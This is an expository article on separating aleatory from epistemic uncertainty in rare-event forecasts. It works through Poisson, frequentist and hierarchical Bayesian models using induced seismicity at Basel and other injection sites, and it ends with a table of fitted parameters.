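# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in forecasts of rare events: what hierarchical Bayesian models add to a frequentist fit

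## Two kinds of uncertainty and the basic model of rare events

A forecast of a rare event, such as a damaging earthquake, a volcanic eruption or an extreme rainstorm, can go wrong because the process is random or because the forecaster does not know the process well. Engineers and statisticians call the randomness aleatory uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. A probability forecast has to account for both, and there is more than one way to combine them.

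In December 2006, engineers were pumping water into hot granite about five kilometres under the Swiss city of Basel to open cracks in the rock. Water could later circulate through the cracks and bring up heat for a power plant. Small earthquakes are part of this method, since the slips that cause them open paths for the water, but a large one could endanger the city. Throughout the operation, someone had to forecast how many earthquakes would occur in the next few hours and how large the largest would be.

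*A Consistent High-Resolution Catalog of Induced Seismicity in Basel* (Herrmann, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the sequence of quakes. The operator began pumping water into the ground on the evening of 2 December and injected 11,570 cubic metres in total. The quakes grew more frequent and stronger as the pressure rose. Early on 8 December one reached a local magnitude of 2.6, and the operator first cut the flow and then, at 11:33, shut the well. The largest quake of the sequence, at magnitude 3.4, struck a little over five hours later, and people felt it up to 20 kilometres away. The operator's insurance paid about 7 million Swiss francs for damage attributed to that quake, according to *Seismic Risk Analysis of the Basel Geothermal (EGS) Project* (Baisch and Martin, 2010), and the project never resumed.

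Swiss authorities are now weighing another deep geothermal project, in the canton of Jura. The next stage is to stimulate the rock, and the canton wants more detailed analyses before that begins (Meyer, *La géothermie profonde piétine*, 2026). The cantonal government will not decide on this stage in 2026, because independent experts have asked the developer for more information (RFJ regional radio, *Le Gouvernement ne se prononcera pas cette année sur la suite*, 2026).

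### Chance and ignorance

A player has tested one loaded die for years and knows that it shows a six on exactly 20 percent of throws. A second loaded die comes from a box in which half the dice show a six 10 percent of the time and half show it 30 percent of the time, and the two kinds look the same.

On a single throw, the two dice are equally likely to show a six, because the chance for the die from the box is the average of 10 and 30 percent, which is also 20 percent. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that the source of the doubt may be irrelevant to someone who must make one prediction now.

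The two dice give different probabilities for results over several throws. With the tested die, the chance of two sixes in a row is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. With the die from the box, it is the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.3, or 5 percent. The chance is higher with the die from the box because a first six raises the probability that it is a 30-percent die from one half to three quarters, which raises the chance of a six on the next throw from 20 to 25 percent. With the tested die, that chance stays at 20 percent after a six.

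If the player continues and sees 15 sixes in 50 throws, the odds that this is a 30-percent die are about 2,000 to one. The player is now almost certain which die it is, but the next throw still has about a 30 percent chance of being a six, and seeing another thousand throws would not make it easier to predict. Wagenmakers, in *Aleatory Uncertainty and the River Rubicon*, gives students the limiting case of someone who knows that a die is fair, and so has no epistemic uncertainty left, but still cannot predict the outcome.

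An appendix to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces "aleatory" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge. It illustrates the distinction with a detector that gives false alarms. Engineers can learn the rate of false alarms by testing the detector, but whether one will sound on a given day remains a matter of chance.

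For a working definition, most of the engineering literature goes back to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?* An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering more data or by refining the model. It is aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. Whether this line marks a real difference in the world is a matter of dispute, but the definition is usable without settling that. In a model with parameters, such as the die's chance of a six, it comes to this:

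- Aleatory uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that would remain if the parameters were known exactly.
- Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the parameters, or about the model itself, which more data or better theory could reduce.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen kept the two apart partly to know where research money might help, and partly because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. An analyst who mislabels it may miss that dependence. For example, throws of the die from the box are independent once the player knows which die it is, but until then each six makes further sixes more probable.

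In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain and improves as the records grow.

### The Poisson process

Dice are thrown a separate time for each outcome, but earthquakes can happen at any moment, so the model uses a rate, such as the number of events per hour, in place of the die's bias. The standard model is the Poisson process. *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) describes its two assumptions. The first is that the number of events in one interval is independent of the number in any separate interval, so a long quiet spell does not make an earthquake "due". The second is that the chance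 of two events in the same very short interval is negligible.

Write λ for the rate and t for the length of the period. The expected number of events is λt, and the probability of exactly n events is

P(N = n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (with 0! equal to 1). Suppose quakes above some size come at half an event per hour, and the forecast is for four hours, so that λt = 2. The formula gives a 14 percent chance of no quake, 27 percent each for one and for two, 18 percent for three, and about 5 percent for five or more. All of this spread is aleatory, because the calculation takes the rate as known.

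For rare events the useful number is often the probability of at least one, which is one minus the probability of none:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λt)

In the example, this probability is 86 percent. When λt is below about 0.1, the probability is nearly equal to λt. An event with a rate of one per hundred years has a nearly 1 percent chance of occurring in any one year.

A constant rate will not do for Basel. Herrmann and colleagues counted up to 2,800 detectable quakes an hour during the pumping, and about 11 a month between mid-2010 and mid-2012. The remedy is to let the rate vary with time, λ(t), and to replace λt by the area under the rate curve over the forecast period:

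Λ = ∫ λ(t) dt, and P(N = n) = Λⁿ e^(−Λ) / n!

If the rate climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 events per hour over four hours, Λ is again 2 and the probabilities are the same as before. A Poisson process whose rate changes over time is called non-homogeneous. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity* (Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues, 2017) uses one to model seismicity at Basel, with a rate that follows the flow of injected water.

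Independence in time is the assumption most open to doubt, since large earthquakes set off aftershocks. Baker defends the Poisson model for ordinary hazard work because it is simple, seems to match observations in most cases, and seldom gives very different final results from more complicated models. For the Basel sequence, Broccardo and colleagues tested whether successive gaps between quakes were related and found no evidence that they were. Herrmann and colleagues later built a finer catalogue, which shows that quakes clustered in the months and years after the pumping stopped. The model is therefore better supported for the days of the injection than for the period afterwards.

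### Learning the rate

A forecaster cannot measure λ directly and must infer it from the events observed so far. Bayes' rule is one way to do this.

Suppose the rock under a new site is either quiet, with 0.5 quakes an hour at the planned flow, or active, with 2 an hour. Before pumping starts, experience elsewhere suggests that four sites in five are quiet. That is the prior, the probability distribution of the parameter before the local data come in:

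f(λ): 0.8 for λ = 0.5, and 0.2 for λ = 2

Pumping starts, and the first four hours bring five quakes. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each candidate value of the parameter. Here it comes straight from the Poisson formula, with n = 5 and t = 4:

L(λ) = P(data | λ) = (4λ)⁵ e^(−4λ) / 5!

The vertical bar means "given". The result is 0.036 for the quiet rate and 0.092 for the active one, so five quakes are about two and a half times as probable on active rock. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior to give the posterior, the distribution of the parameter after the data:

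f(λ | data) = c × L(λ) × f(λ)

The constant c only scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Before scaling, the value is 0.8 × 0.036 for the quiet rate and 0.2 × 0.092 for the active rate. After scaling, these become 61 and 39 percent.

The forecaster is now less sure of the rate than before the pumping began. As the National Academies appendix warns, more information can increase uncertainty. "Reducible" in the definition of epistemic uncertainty means reducible in the long run. If the next four hours bring nine quakes, the same calculation, with the 61 and 39 percent as its new prior, gives the active rate a probability of 99.8 percent. The remaining uncertainty is almost wholly aleatory. The forecaster would expect about eight quakes in the following four hours, and any count from four to twelve would be unremarkable.

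In real forecasts, the rate can take any value in a range, so the prior and posterior are curves and the sums become integrals, but the rule is the same. Some statisticians object to the prior. The Poisson formula uses probability to describe how quakes scatter in time, while the prior uses it to describe a state of knowledge about a single site, whose rock is already either quiet or active. *Two faces of probability*, from Understanding Uncertainty, cites Ian Hacking's term for this double use, the "Janus-faced" nature of probability.

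### How large the largest may be

The second half of the Basel question concerns size. Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, and in 1944 Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described the proportion with a simple law. If λₘ is the rate of quakes above magnitude m, then

log₁₀ λₘ = a − b × m

The number a sets the overall level of activity, and b, called the b-value, sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. When b = 1, which is typical of natural earthquakes, each unit increase in magnitude makes them ten times rarer. The share of earthquakes above magnitude 1 that exceed magnitude 3 is 10^(−2b), or one in a hundred when b = 1.

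The law joins easily to the Poisson process if the size of a quake does not depend on its timing. A forecaster multiplies the expected number of quakes by the share that exceed the size of interest, and puts the result into the formula for at least one. Broccardo and colleagues fitted b at six injection sites and found values from 0.77 to 1.6. For a period in which 20 quakes above magnitude 1 are expected, that range gives the following:

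| b-value | Share of quakes above magnitude 1 that exceed 3 | Chance of at least one above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 1 in 35 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1.6 | 1 in 1,585 | 1.3% |

The expected number of quakes is the same in every row. A planner who knows only that the new site resembles those six could defend a forecast of 1 percent or of 44 percent. A better model of chance would not help the planner choose between them, because the missing knowledge is about b.

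The law is also only a model. In its plain form it has no upper limit on magnitude, although the finite size of faults must impose one, and seismologists often use a version with a cap. At Basel, Herrmann and colleagues found that the law did not hold while water was being injected. A fit to their whole catalogue for late 2006 gave b = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.01, but the quakes above about magnitude 1 followed a much steeper line, with b = 1.68, so the overall fit predicted too many large events. They could not tell whether the cause lay in the rock or in the difficulty of detecting small quakes when hundreds overlap. In either case, the small standard error measured only how precisely the data determined b if the law held. It did not include the uncertainty about whether the law held, which mattered more.

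Before the pumps start, a forecaster knows neither the rate nor the b-value. The forecaster can estimate both and treat the estimates as exact, or can treat both as uncertain and give each a probability distribution. Broccardo and colleagues took the second approach for Basel, and Shcherbakov (2024) took it in *A Stochastic Model for Induced Seismicity at the Geothermal Systems* for the largest expected quakes at The Geysers, a geothermal field in California. The second approach takes more work and requires choosing and defending a prior.

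## The frequentist view: parameters are fixed and estimated from the data

A forecaster who does not want to choose a prior can use frequentist statistics, which defines probability as long-run frequency. On this view, the rock under a site produces quakes at one true rate for a given flow of water. That rate is unknown but fixed, so it has no probability distribution. The forecaster estimates it from the quakes at the site and judges the method by how often it gives right answers over many uses.

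### A fixed but unknown number

Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, compared most parameters to the thousandth decimal of π. He did not know the digit, but it is fixed, so the probability that it lies in any given range is either zero or one. He thought that a prior probability "has no meaning" for such parameters. A digit picked at random from π does have a probability distribution. But even when a parameter varies at random, he added, its distribution is usually unknown.

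Neyman could have accepted the prior for the die, because the player drew it at random from a box with half the dice of each kind. Geothermal sites are not drawn at random from a population with known proportions of quiet and active rock, so a prior that makes four sites in five quiet depends on someone's judgement that past sites are a fair guide to the new one. A developer and a canton may judge this differently. A prior meant to be neutral does not remove the problem, because it can be very informative, as *Constraints versus Priors* shows with simple examples. If physics sets limits on a parameter, a frequentist can use them directly, while a Bayesian must also decide how to spread probability within them.

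The frequentist reports a confidence interval for the rate rather than a probability distribution. The forecaster calculates this range from the data by a rule that produces a range containing the true value in a stated share of uses, often 95 percent, whatever that value is. The true value is fixed, while the range varies from one data set to the next. The 95 percent therefore describes the rule, not the range calculated from a particular data set. Suppose that range runs from 1 to 3 and the true value is 5. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, pointed out that it would be absurd to say that 5 has a 95 percent probability of lying between 1 and 3.

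Rare events seem hard to fit into this view because they offer little repetition. Engineers stimulated the rock under Basel only once, for example. Neyman argued that the long run can consist of different problems. If a statistician estimates a thousand unrelated quantities and computes a valid 95 percent interval for each, about 950 of the intervals will contain the true value. Vos and Holbert (2019) argue in *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* that frequentists seldom need repetition at all, because they can interpret a probability as a proportion and apply it to a single random sample.

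Error rates of this kind are averages over all the data sets that might have occurred, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) objects that they do not show how well the method performs on the one that did occur. Neyman himself described an awkward case in which two statisticians apply two valid rules to the same data, and one gets a range of 1 to 3 while the other gets 4 to 5. He advised their client to compare the long-run properties of the two rules and then choose. That is good advice before the data arrive, but it does not tell an official who already has both ranges how probable either one is.

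### The plain fit

Suppose instruments record N quakes in T days, and the rate is constant. The Poisson formula gives the likelihood of a rate λ:

L(λ) = (λT)ᴺ e^(−λT) / N!

The maximum likelihood estimate is the rate under which the observed count would have been most probable. The logarithm of the likelihood peaks at the same rate and is easier to work with:

ln L(λ) = N ln λ − λT + terms without λ

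Its slope is N/λ − T, which is zero at the peak, so

λ̂ = N / T

The hat marks an estimate. The result is what common sense suggests, the number of quakes divided by the number of days.

A plug-in forecast inserts this estimate into the model as if it were exact. Three quakes in five days give a rate of 0.6 a day, so the forecaster expects three more in the next five days. The Poisson formula gives a 91.6 percent chance of five or fewer and a 96.6 percent chance of six or fewer. The 95 percent upper limit is therefore six, the smallest count whose cumulative probability is at least 95 percent.

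*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) estimates that many hundreds of papers use forecasts of this type, including recent ones on extreme winds, wildfires, heatwaves and overflowing dams. It also cites simulations in which these forecasts gave extreme values too little probability.

The weakness is clearest when no events have been observed. If there are no quakes in five days, the estimated rate is zero, and the Poisson formula then gives no chance of a quake tomorrow or in the next thousand years. Five quiet days are poor evidence for that, because a site that averages one quake every ten days would stay quiet for five days about 61 percent of the time.

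### Bounds on the rate

A frequentist does not have to stop at the estimate. After five quiet days, the forecaster can ask how high the rate could be before such a quiet spell became surprising. The probability of no quakes in T days is e^(−λT), and it falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore

λ ≤ 3 / T

For five days this is 0.6 quakes a day. If the true rate is higher, five quiet days occur less than 5 percent of the time, so a forecaster who always follows this rule will rarely set the bound too low. Fifty quiet days would lower the bound to 0.06 a day.

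The same reasoning works for other counts. After three earthquakes in five days, the estimate is 0.6 a day, and the two-sided 95 percent interval runs from 0.12 to 1.75, so the upper limit is about 14 times the lower. Frequentists use this interval to report epistemic uncertainty. It does not use a prior, and it narrows as data accumulate.

However, the bound is a poor substitute for the rate in a forecast. After five quiet days, a forecaster who puts the bound of 0.6 a day into the Poisson formula gets a 95 percent chance of at least one quake in the next five, which is far too high for a record with no quakes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, studied the similar case of a proportion with no observed cases. They warn that cautious upper bounds may backfire when analysts use them in further predictions or decisions, and they recommend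 a prior that includes all the available information. Frequentists can instead set limits directly on the future count.

### Limits on the next count

*Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) reviews ways to construct these intervals. One method works for Poisson counts of any size, including zero, by removing the unknown rate from the problem.

Let X be the count in the first five days and Y the count in the next five. Both have a Poisson distribution with the same unknown mean, μ = 5λ, and their total has a Poisson distribution with mean 2μ. The probability that X equals x, given that the total is x + y, is

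[μˣ e^(−μ) / x!] × [μʸ e^(−μ) / y!] ÷ [(2μ)^(x+y) e^(−2μ) / (x+y)!] = (x+y)! / (x! y!) × (1/2)^(x+y)

The unknown mean cancels, leaving a binomial distribution with probability one half, the same as for the number of heads in x + y tosses of a fair coin. This is because if the rate is constant, each quake in the ten days is equally likely to fall in either half.

The forecaster has seen three quakes and tests possible values of the next count. If nine more come, three of the twelve quakes will have fallen in the first half. The chance of three or fewer heads in twelve tosses is 7.3 percent, which is above 5 percent, so nine is within the limit. If ten more come, three of the thirteen quakes will have fallen in the first half. The chance of three or fewer heads in thirteen tosses is 4.6 percent, so ten is outside the limit. The 95 percent upper limit is therefore nine, compared with six for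 the plug-in forecast.

Splits as lopsided as the excluded ones occur at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the true rate, so over repeated use the next count will exceed the limit in at most 5 percent of cases. The method also works when no quakes have been recorded. After five days without a quake, the limit for the next five days is four. If four quakes occur across the two periods, the chance that all of them fall in the second is 6.3 percent. For five quakes the chance is 3.1 percent, which is below the 5 percent threshold.

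The gap between six and nine comes from the error in the estimated rate. Suppose the record lasts T days and the forecast covers the next t days. The plug-in forecast expects λ̂t events, and the difference between the actual count and this number has the variance

λt + λt² / T

The first term is the random scatter of the future count, which is aleatory. The second comes from estimating the rate, and is epistemic. A plug-in forecast includes only the first. The share that it leaves out is t / (T + t), so it depends on the length of the forecast relative to the record. For forecasts of other lengths, the coin in the method above is no longer fair, and the chance that a quake falls in the first period becomes T / (T + t). After three quakes in five days, the limits are as follows:

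| Length of forecast | Plug-in 95% limit | Frequentist prediction limit | Share of variance from estimating the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 3 | 17% |
| 5 days | 6 | 9 | 50% |
| 15 days | 14 | 25 | 75% |

A plug-in forecast therefore leaves out little of the variance when it uses several days of records to predict the next few hours, but it leaves out half when it uses fifty years of records to predict the next fifty. Tian and colleagues omit the plug-in method from their list for Poisson counts for this reason. A larger sample does not fix this problem if the forecast period grows in proportion.

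Prediction limits of this sort are easy to obtain. *Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models* (2020) points to a function in an R package that computes four types. Their accuracy depends on the model, however. The coin argument requires the same rate in both periods, or at least a known ratio between the two expected counts. If the rate is proportional to the flow of water, as in the model that Broccardo and colleagues use during injection, the volume injected can replace the number of days.

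The argument also requires quakes to be independent, and aftershocks would make the limits too narrow. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) allows for such clustering by multiplying the variance by a factor estimated from earlier counts. A factor of two would increase the standard error by 41 percent. A forecaster needs several counts to estimate the factor, so it can't be estimated from a single total of three quakes.

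### Bootstrap prediction and predictive likelihood

In more complicated models, the unknown parameters seldom cancel, but the forecaster can use simulation. In a calibration bootstrap, the computer generates many artificial records from the fitted model, each with an artificial future value. It refits the model to each record, computes the plug-in forecast's upper limit, and counts how often the future value stays below it. If the 95 percent limits hold only 90 percent of the time, the forecaster raises the nominal level until the simulated success rate is 95 percent, then applies that level to the real data. As the number of observations n grows, the error in the success rate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n², compared with 1/n for the plug-in forecast.

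A simpler version, the direct bootstrap, averages the forecasts from the refitted models. Tian and colleagues found that it did no better than the plug-in method in simulations with two continuous distributions, and they advise against it.

Neither version helps after a period with no events, because the estimated rate is then zero and a model with a rate of zero generates only empty records. Forecasts of extremes need the far tail of the distribution, but one standard formula for the whole calibrated distribution fails there. The plug-in probability of staying below a value is very close to one in the far tail, and computers store numbers with too little precision for the formula to work.

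Predictive likelihood instead gives every possible future count a weight. In David Hinkley's 1979 version, the weight of a future count y is the binomial probability derived above, with x fixed at the observed count. The forecaster scales the weights to add up to one and treats the result as a forecast distribution. After three quakes in five days, its 95 percent limit is again nine, and it gives a 17 percent chance of more than six quakes in the next five days, compared with 3.4 percent in the plug-in forecast. After five quiet days, it gives a 50 percent chance of at least one quake in the next five, compared with zero in the plug-in forecast.

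Predictive likelihood needs a sufficient statistic, a summary that holds everything the data can reveal about the parameter. For a constant Poisson rate, the total count is sufficient. The usual models for the size of extreme events have no such statistic, which Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, say limits the use of predictive likelihood there. They develop plug-in and Bayesian forecasts instead, and prove that the intervals from both reach their stated success rate as the sample grows. That proof gives little assurance when the sample has only a handful of large events. Frequentist tools are therefore better for forecasting the number of events than the size of the largest.

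### What the plain fit leaves out

Broccardo and colleagues say the frequentist approach treats the rate as unknown but fixed, and they infer that it accounts for only aleatory uncertainty. They also equate it with the plug-in forecast, which omits parameter uncertainty. Their criticism is right about plug-in forecasts but not about frequentist statistics in general, since a prediction limit treats the rate as fixed and still allows for the error in estimating it.

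Gelman (2018), a prominent Bayesian, concedes that "anything Bayesian can be done non-Bayesianly". A statistician can summarise a posterior distribution, call the summary an estimator, and study how often it is right. For example, Hinkley's forecast for Poisson counts is exactly the distribution that a Bayesian gets by giving all rates equal prior weight.

Even Neyman accepted something like a prior when a problem is one of many similar problems. His example was a clinic that measures blood sugar in thousands of patients. Each patient's true level is fixed, but the levels vary across patients, and their distribution can improve each estimate. The clinic has to infer that distribution from imperfect measurements, and Neyman praised Herbert Robbins's empirical Bayes theory, a forerunner of today's shrinkage and random-effects models, as a brilliant way to do it. A forecaster of induced earthquakes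 could use the distribution across sites in the same way, but Broccardo and colleagues had only six sites.

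## The hierarchical Bayesian view: parameters are random variables

Bayesians agree with frequentists that a site has only one rate of earthquakes, but they give that rate a probability distribution and therefore call it a random variable. The distribution describes how much the forecaster knows about the rate, not fluctuations in the rate itself. A hierarchical model builds this distribution partly from what happened at other sites.

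### What a distribution over a fixed rate means

If someone tosses a coin and covers it before anyone sees it, the result is fixed, but people will still take even odds on heads. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of methods for assessing earthquake hazard, argues that a rational person should bet the same way before and after the toss. It similarly interprets the probabilities in earthquake models as the analyst's uncertainty about the actual state of nature. An analyst with a long record and no other information can use the frequency of past large earthquakes as the probability of another. But whether one strikes soon depends largely on the present condition of the crust near the site, which the analyst does not know.

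By the same reasoning, a Bayesian who has not looked up the thousandth decimal of π would give each possible digit a probability of 10 percent, whereas Neyman allowed only zero or one. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) say in *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* that Bayesian statistics did not spread widely until the late twentieth century because many people believed that probability applied only to aleatory uncertainty.

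Agrell, Dahl and Hafver (2021), in *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*, describe how new data change the distribution of the parameter but not the rest of the model. For example, five days without an event make low rates more plausible, but the Poisson formula for a given rate stays the same.

A forecaster can arrive at such a distribution without believing in a true rate. Suppose a forecaster judges an endless series of days, each with or without a quake, to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes does not affect their joint probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that this forecaster's probabilities must match those of a model in which every day has the same unknown chance of a quake, and that chance has a probability distribution.

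### Three levels

A hierarchical model for the number of quakes N in t days can have three levels:

1. Events, given the site's rate: N | λ ~ Poisson(λt)
2. The site's rate, given a population of sites: λ | α, β ~ Gamma(α, β)
3. Beliefs about that population: α, β ~ h(α, β)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution". The gamma distribution is a common choice for rates because it covers only positive numbers and can be narrow or broad. Its shape α and rate β are hyperparameters, numbers that determine the distribution of site rates. Although β is called a rate, here it is a length of time. The average site has α/β quakes a day. The distribution h describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the population of sites, for example about how much sites differ.

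The second level treats the sites as exchangeable, meaning that before the data arrive, the forecaster has no reason to expect more quakes at one site than at another. If one site lies on a large fault, the model should let the expected rate depend on the fault. Baker and Gupta (2016), in *Bayesian Treatment of Induced Seismicity in Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis*, use operational factors to set their priors for future earthquakes and then update those priors with observations.

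A simpler model would skip the second level and assume that all sites share one rate. Jia, Hou and Papadimitriou (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability Updating using Data*, warn that this produces overconfident forecasts. The uncertainty about a shared parameter shrinks as data accumulate, even if the datasets differ. With thousands of quakes recorded at six sites, we can estimate the average rate there to within a few percent, but the rate at a seventh site may still be ten times that average or a tenth of it.

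### A site with no quakes

Suppose, for now, that the forecaster knows the population well and can fix the hyperparameters at α = 2 and β = 10 days. The prior for the rate at a new site is then

f(λ) = 100 λ e^(−10λ)

with a mean of 0.2 quakes a day and a standard deviation of 0.14. The first five days bring no quakes. The probability of this at a given rate is e^(−5λ), so Bayes' rule gives

f(λ | no quakes) ∝ λ e^(−10λ) × e^(−5λ) = λ e^(−15λ)

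where ∝ means "proportional to". This is another gamma distribution, with shape 2 and rate 15 days, and its mean is 0.13 quakes a day. In general, N quakes in T days add N to the shape and T to the rate. The prior therefore has the same weight as a record of two quakes in ten days.

To forecast the next five days, the forecaster works out the Poisson probability for each possible rate and averages the results over the posterior. The outcome is the predictive distribution. For no quakes, the average is

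P(N = 0) = ∫ e^(−5λ) × 225 λ e^(−15λ) dλ = (15/20)² = 0.56

so the chance of at least one quake is 44 percent. Before the five quiet days it was 56 percent, and another five would lower it to 36 percent. The plug-in forecast from the same record gives a chance of zero.

If the first five days had brought three quakes instead, the posterior would have shape 5 and rate 15 days, with a mean of 0.33 a day. That lies between the site's own average of 0.6 and the population's average of 0.2:

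0.33 = (10/15) × 0.2 + (5/15) × 0.6

The estimate gives the population as much weight as ten days of local data, and the local record has five days. Statisticians call this partial pooling. They estimate each site from both its own data and the other sites, weighting each source by how informative it is. After 90 days of local records, the population would have only a tenth of the weight. Whether partial pooling makes forecasts more accurate depends on how well the other sites represent the new one.

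### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance divides the uncertainty in the forecast into its two parts:

Var(N) = E[Var(N | λ)] + Var(E[N | λ])

Here E means the average over the posterior. The term E[Var(N | λ)] is the scatter that would remain if the rate were known, averaged over the possible rates, so it is aleatory. The term Var(E[N | λ]) is the variance of the expected count that comes from not knowing the rate, so it is epistemic. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, λt, which makes the formula easy to use:

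Var(N) = t × E[λ] + t² × Var(λ)

After the five quiet days, the posterior mean of λ is 2/15 and its variance is 2/225. For the number of events in the next five days, the aleatory part of the predictive variance is 5 × 2/15 = 0.67 and the epistemic part is 25 × 2/225 = 0.22. The total is 0.89, so a quarter of it comes from uncertainty about λ.

The epistemic share was t / (T + t) for the frequentist prediction, which came to a half with a five-day record. In the gamma model it is t / (β + T + t), so the prior acts like ten extra days of records. This makes the forecast sharper, but that is an improvement only if giving the population that much weight is justified. The epistemic share also grows with the length of the forecast, from 6 percent for the next day to 67 percent for the next thirty days.

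### Why the order of averaging matters

A shortcut, which engineers call the ergodic approximation, is to average the rate first and then use the Poisson formula once. The average rate is 2/15 a day, so the expected count for the next five days is 0.67, and the formula gives a 49 percent chance of at least one quake. The approximation treats the unknown rate as if it took a fresh value from moment to moment, so that high and low values would even out within a single forecast.

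| Quakes in the next five days | Average the probabilities (correct) | Average the rate first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% |
| One | 28% | 34% |
| Two | 11% | 11% |
| Three or more | 5.1% | 3.0% |

Both columns have the same expected count, but the shortcut gives too little probability to both a quiet period and a cluster of quakes. The rate stays the same for all five days, so there will probably be no quakes if it is low, and several become likely if it is high. Averaging the rate first removes both possibilities and treats the site as moderately active.

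Like throws of the die from the box, the quakes depend on one another through a shared unknown, even though none triggers another. If no quakes occur in the next five days, the chance of at least one in the five days after that is 36 percent. If three occur, it is 67 percent. Under the ergodic approximation, it would be 49 percent in either case. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that quakes with a shared epistemic uncertainty cannot form a Poisson process. They form one only for a given value of the parameters, so the averaging over parameters has to come last.

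The same problem occurs in earthquake engineering. Broccardo, Galanis and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic resilience assessment of civil systems*, consider a building whose loss of performance is the strength of the shaking multiplied by an unknown response factor. The shaking differs from one earthquake to the next, but the building's response factor stays the same. They therefore calculate the chance of at least one severe loss for each possible factor, then average the results. Averaging over the factor first, as if it changed with each earthquake, usually gives an upper bound on that chance. An analyst who starts from a ready-made curve of loss against shaking may be unable to do the correct calculation, because the curve already combines the two uncertainties.

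The shortcut gives an upper bound only for the chance of at least one event. For three or more quakes, it gives little more than half the correct probability. An insurer that could pay for one damaging quake but not three would underestimate its risk if it relied on the shortcut.

The size of the error depends on the number of events expected. For the next day, the correct chance of at least one quake is 12.1 percent, and the shortcut gives 12.5 percent. For the next thirty days, the correct chance of no quakes is 11 percent, but the shortcut gives 2 percent. The correct chance of ten or more is 7.5 percent, but the shortcut gives 0.8 percent. Beck (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, reports a similar pattern for buildings. Earlier work had found the error negligible when the annual rate of collapse is small, but it can become significant over a building's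 lifetime.

### A model for injected water

In their 2017 model of induced earthquakes, Broccardo and colleagues replace the constant rate with one that follows the pumps. While water is flowing, the rate of quakes is proportional to the flow q(t):

λ(t) = 10^(a_fb − b m₀) × q(t)

After the operator shuts the well at time tₛ, the rate decays exponentially from its last value:

λ(t) = 10^(a_fb − b m₀) × q(tₛ) × e^(−(t − tₛ)/τ)

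The number m₀ is the smallest magnitude that the instruments record reliably. The model has three unknown parameters:

- The activation feedback, a_fb, sets how many quakes each cubic metre of water causes. An increase of one means ten times as many.
- The b-value is the one in the Gutenberg–Richter law.
- The relaxation time, τ, sets how slowly the quakes die away after the well closes.

The factor 10^(a_fb − b m₀) is the Gutenberg–Richter law again, with activity counted per cubic metre of water instead of per unit of time. The area under the decay curve is the number of quakes still to come at shut-in, which equals the number that pumping at the final flow for a further time τ would have caused.

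The authors treat a_fb as a statistical parameter and do not commit to a physical explanation of it. It is equivalent to a quantity in one theory of how water pressure spreads through rock, but another theory can also account for it. The authors also say that one could use a different rate model without changing the rest of the framework.

To check the curve, they rescaled time so that the model's expected rate was one quake per unit of the new time. If the model is right, the rescaled times should look like those of a Poisson process with a constant rate. The Basel quakes passed this test whether the curve came from the maximum likelihood estimate, the most probable parameters under the posterior, the posterior mean, or the rate averaged over the whole posterior. The four curves overlapped. The choice of method hardly matters once the full sequence of quakes has been recorded, because little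 doubt about the total remains. It matters far more before or soon after pumping starts.

### From six experiments to a prior

For a new site, the model needs a prior for all three parameters, which Broccardo and colleagues derive from six past experiments. Mignan, Broccardo and colleagues (2017) fitted the same model to the same experiments in *Induced seismicity closed-form traffic light system for actuarial decision-making*. Their estimates differ slightly from those used for the prior, but still show how much the sites vary. The last column below follows from their estimates.

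| Experiment | a_fb | b | τ (days) | Water per quake above magnitude 1 (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, Switzerland, 2006 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 30 |
| Garvin, Oklahoma, 2011 | −1.35 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 130 |
| KTB borehole, Germany, 1994, first stage | −1.35 | 0.98 | 0.03 (unreliable) | 210 |
| KTB borehole, second stage | −1.65 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 330 |
| Paradox Valley, Colorado, 1994 | −2.40 | 1.08 | 4.13 | 3,000 |
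| Newberry, Oregon, 2012 | −2.80 | 0.80 | 12.59 | 4,000 |
| Newberry, 2014, first stage | −1.60 | 0.98 | 3.55 | 380 |
| Newberry, 2014, second stage | −1.60 | 1.05 | 3.16 | 450 |

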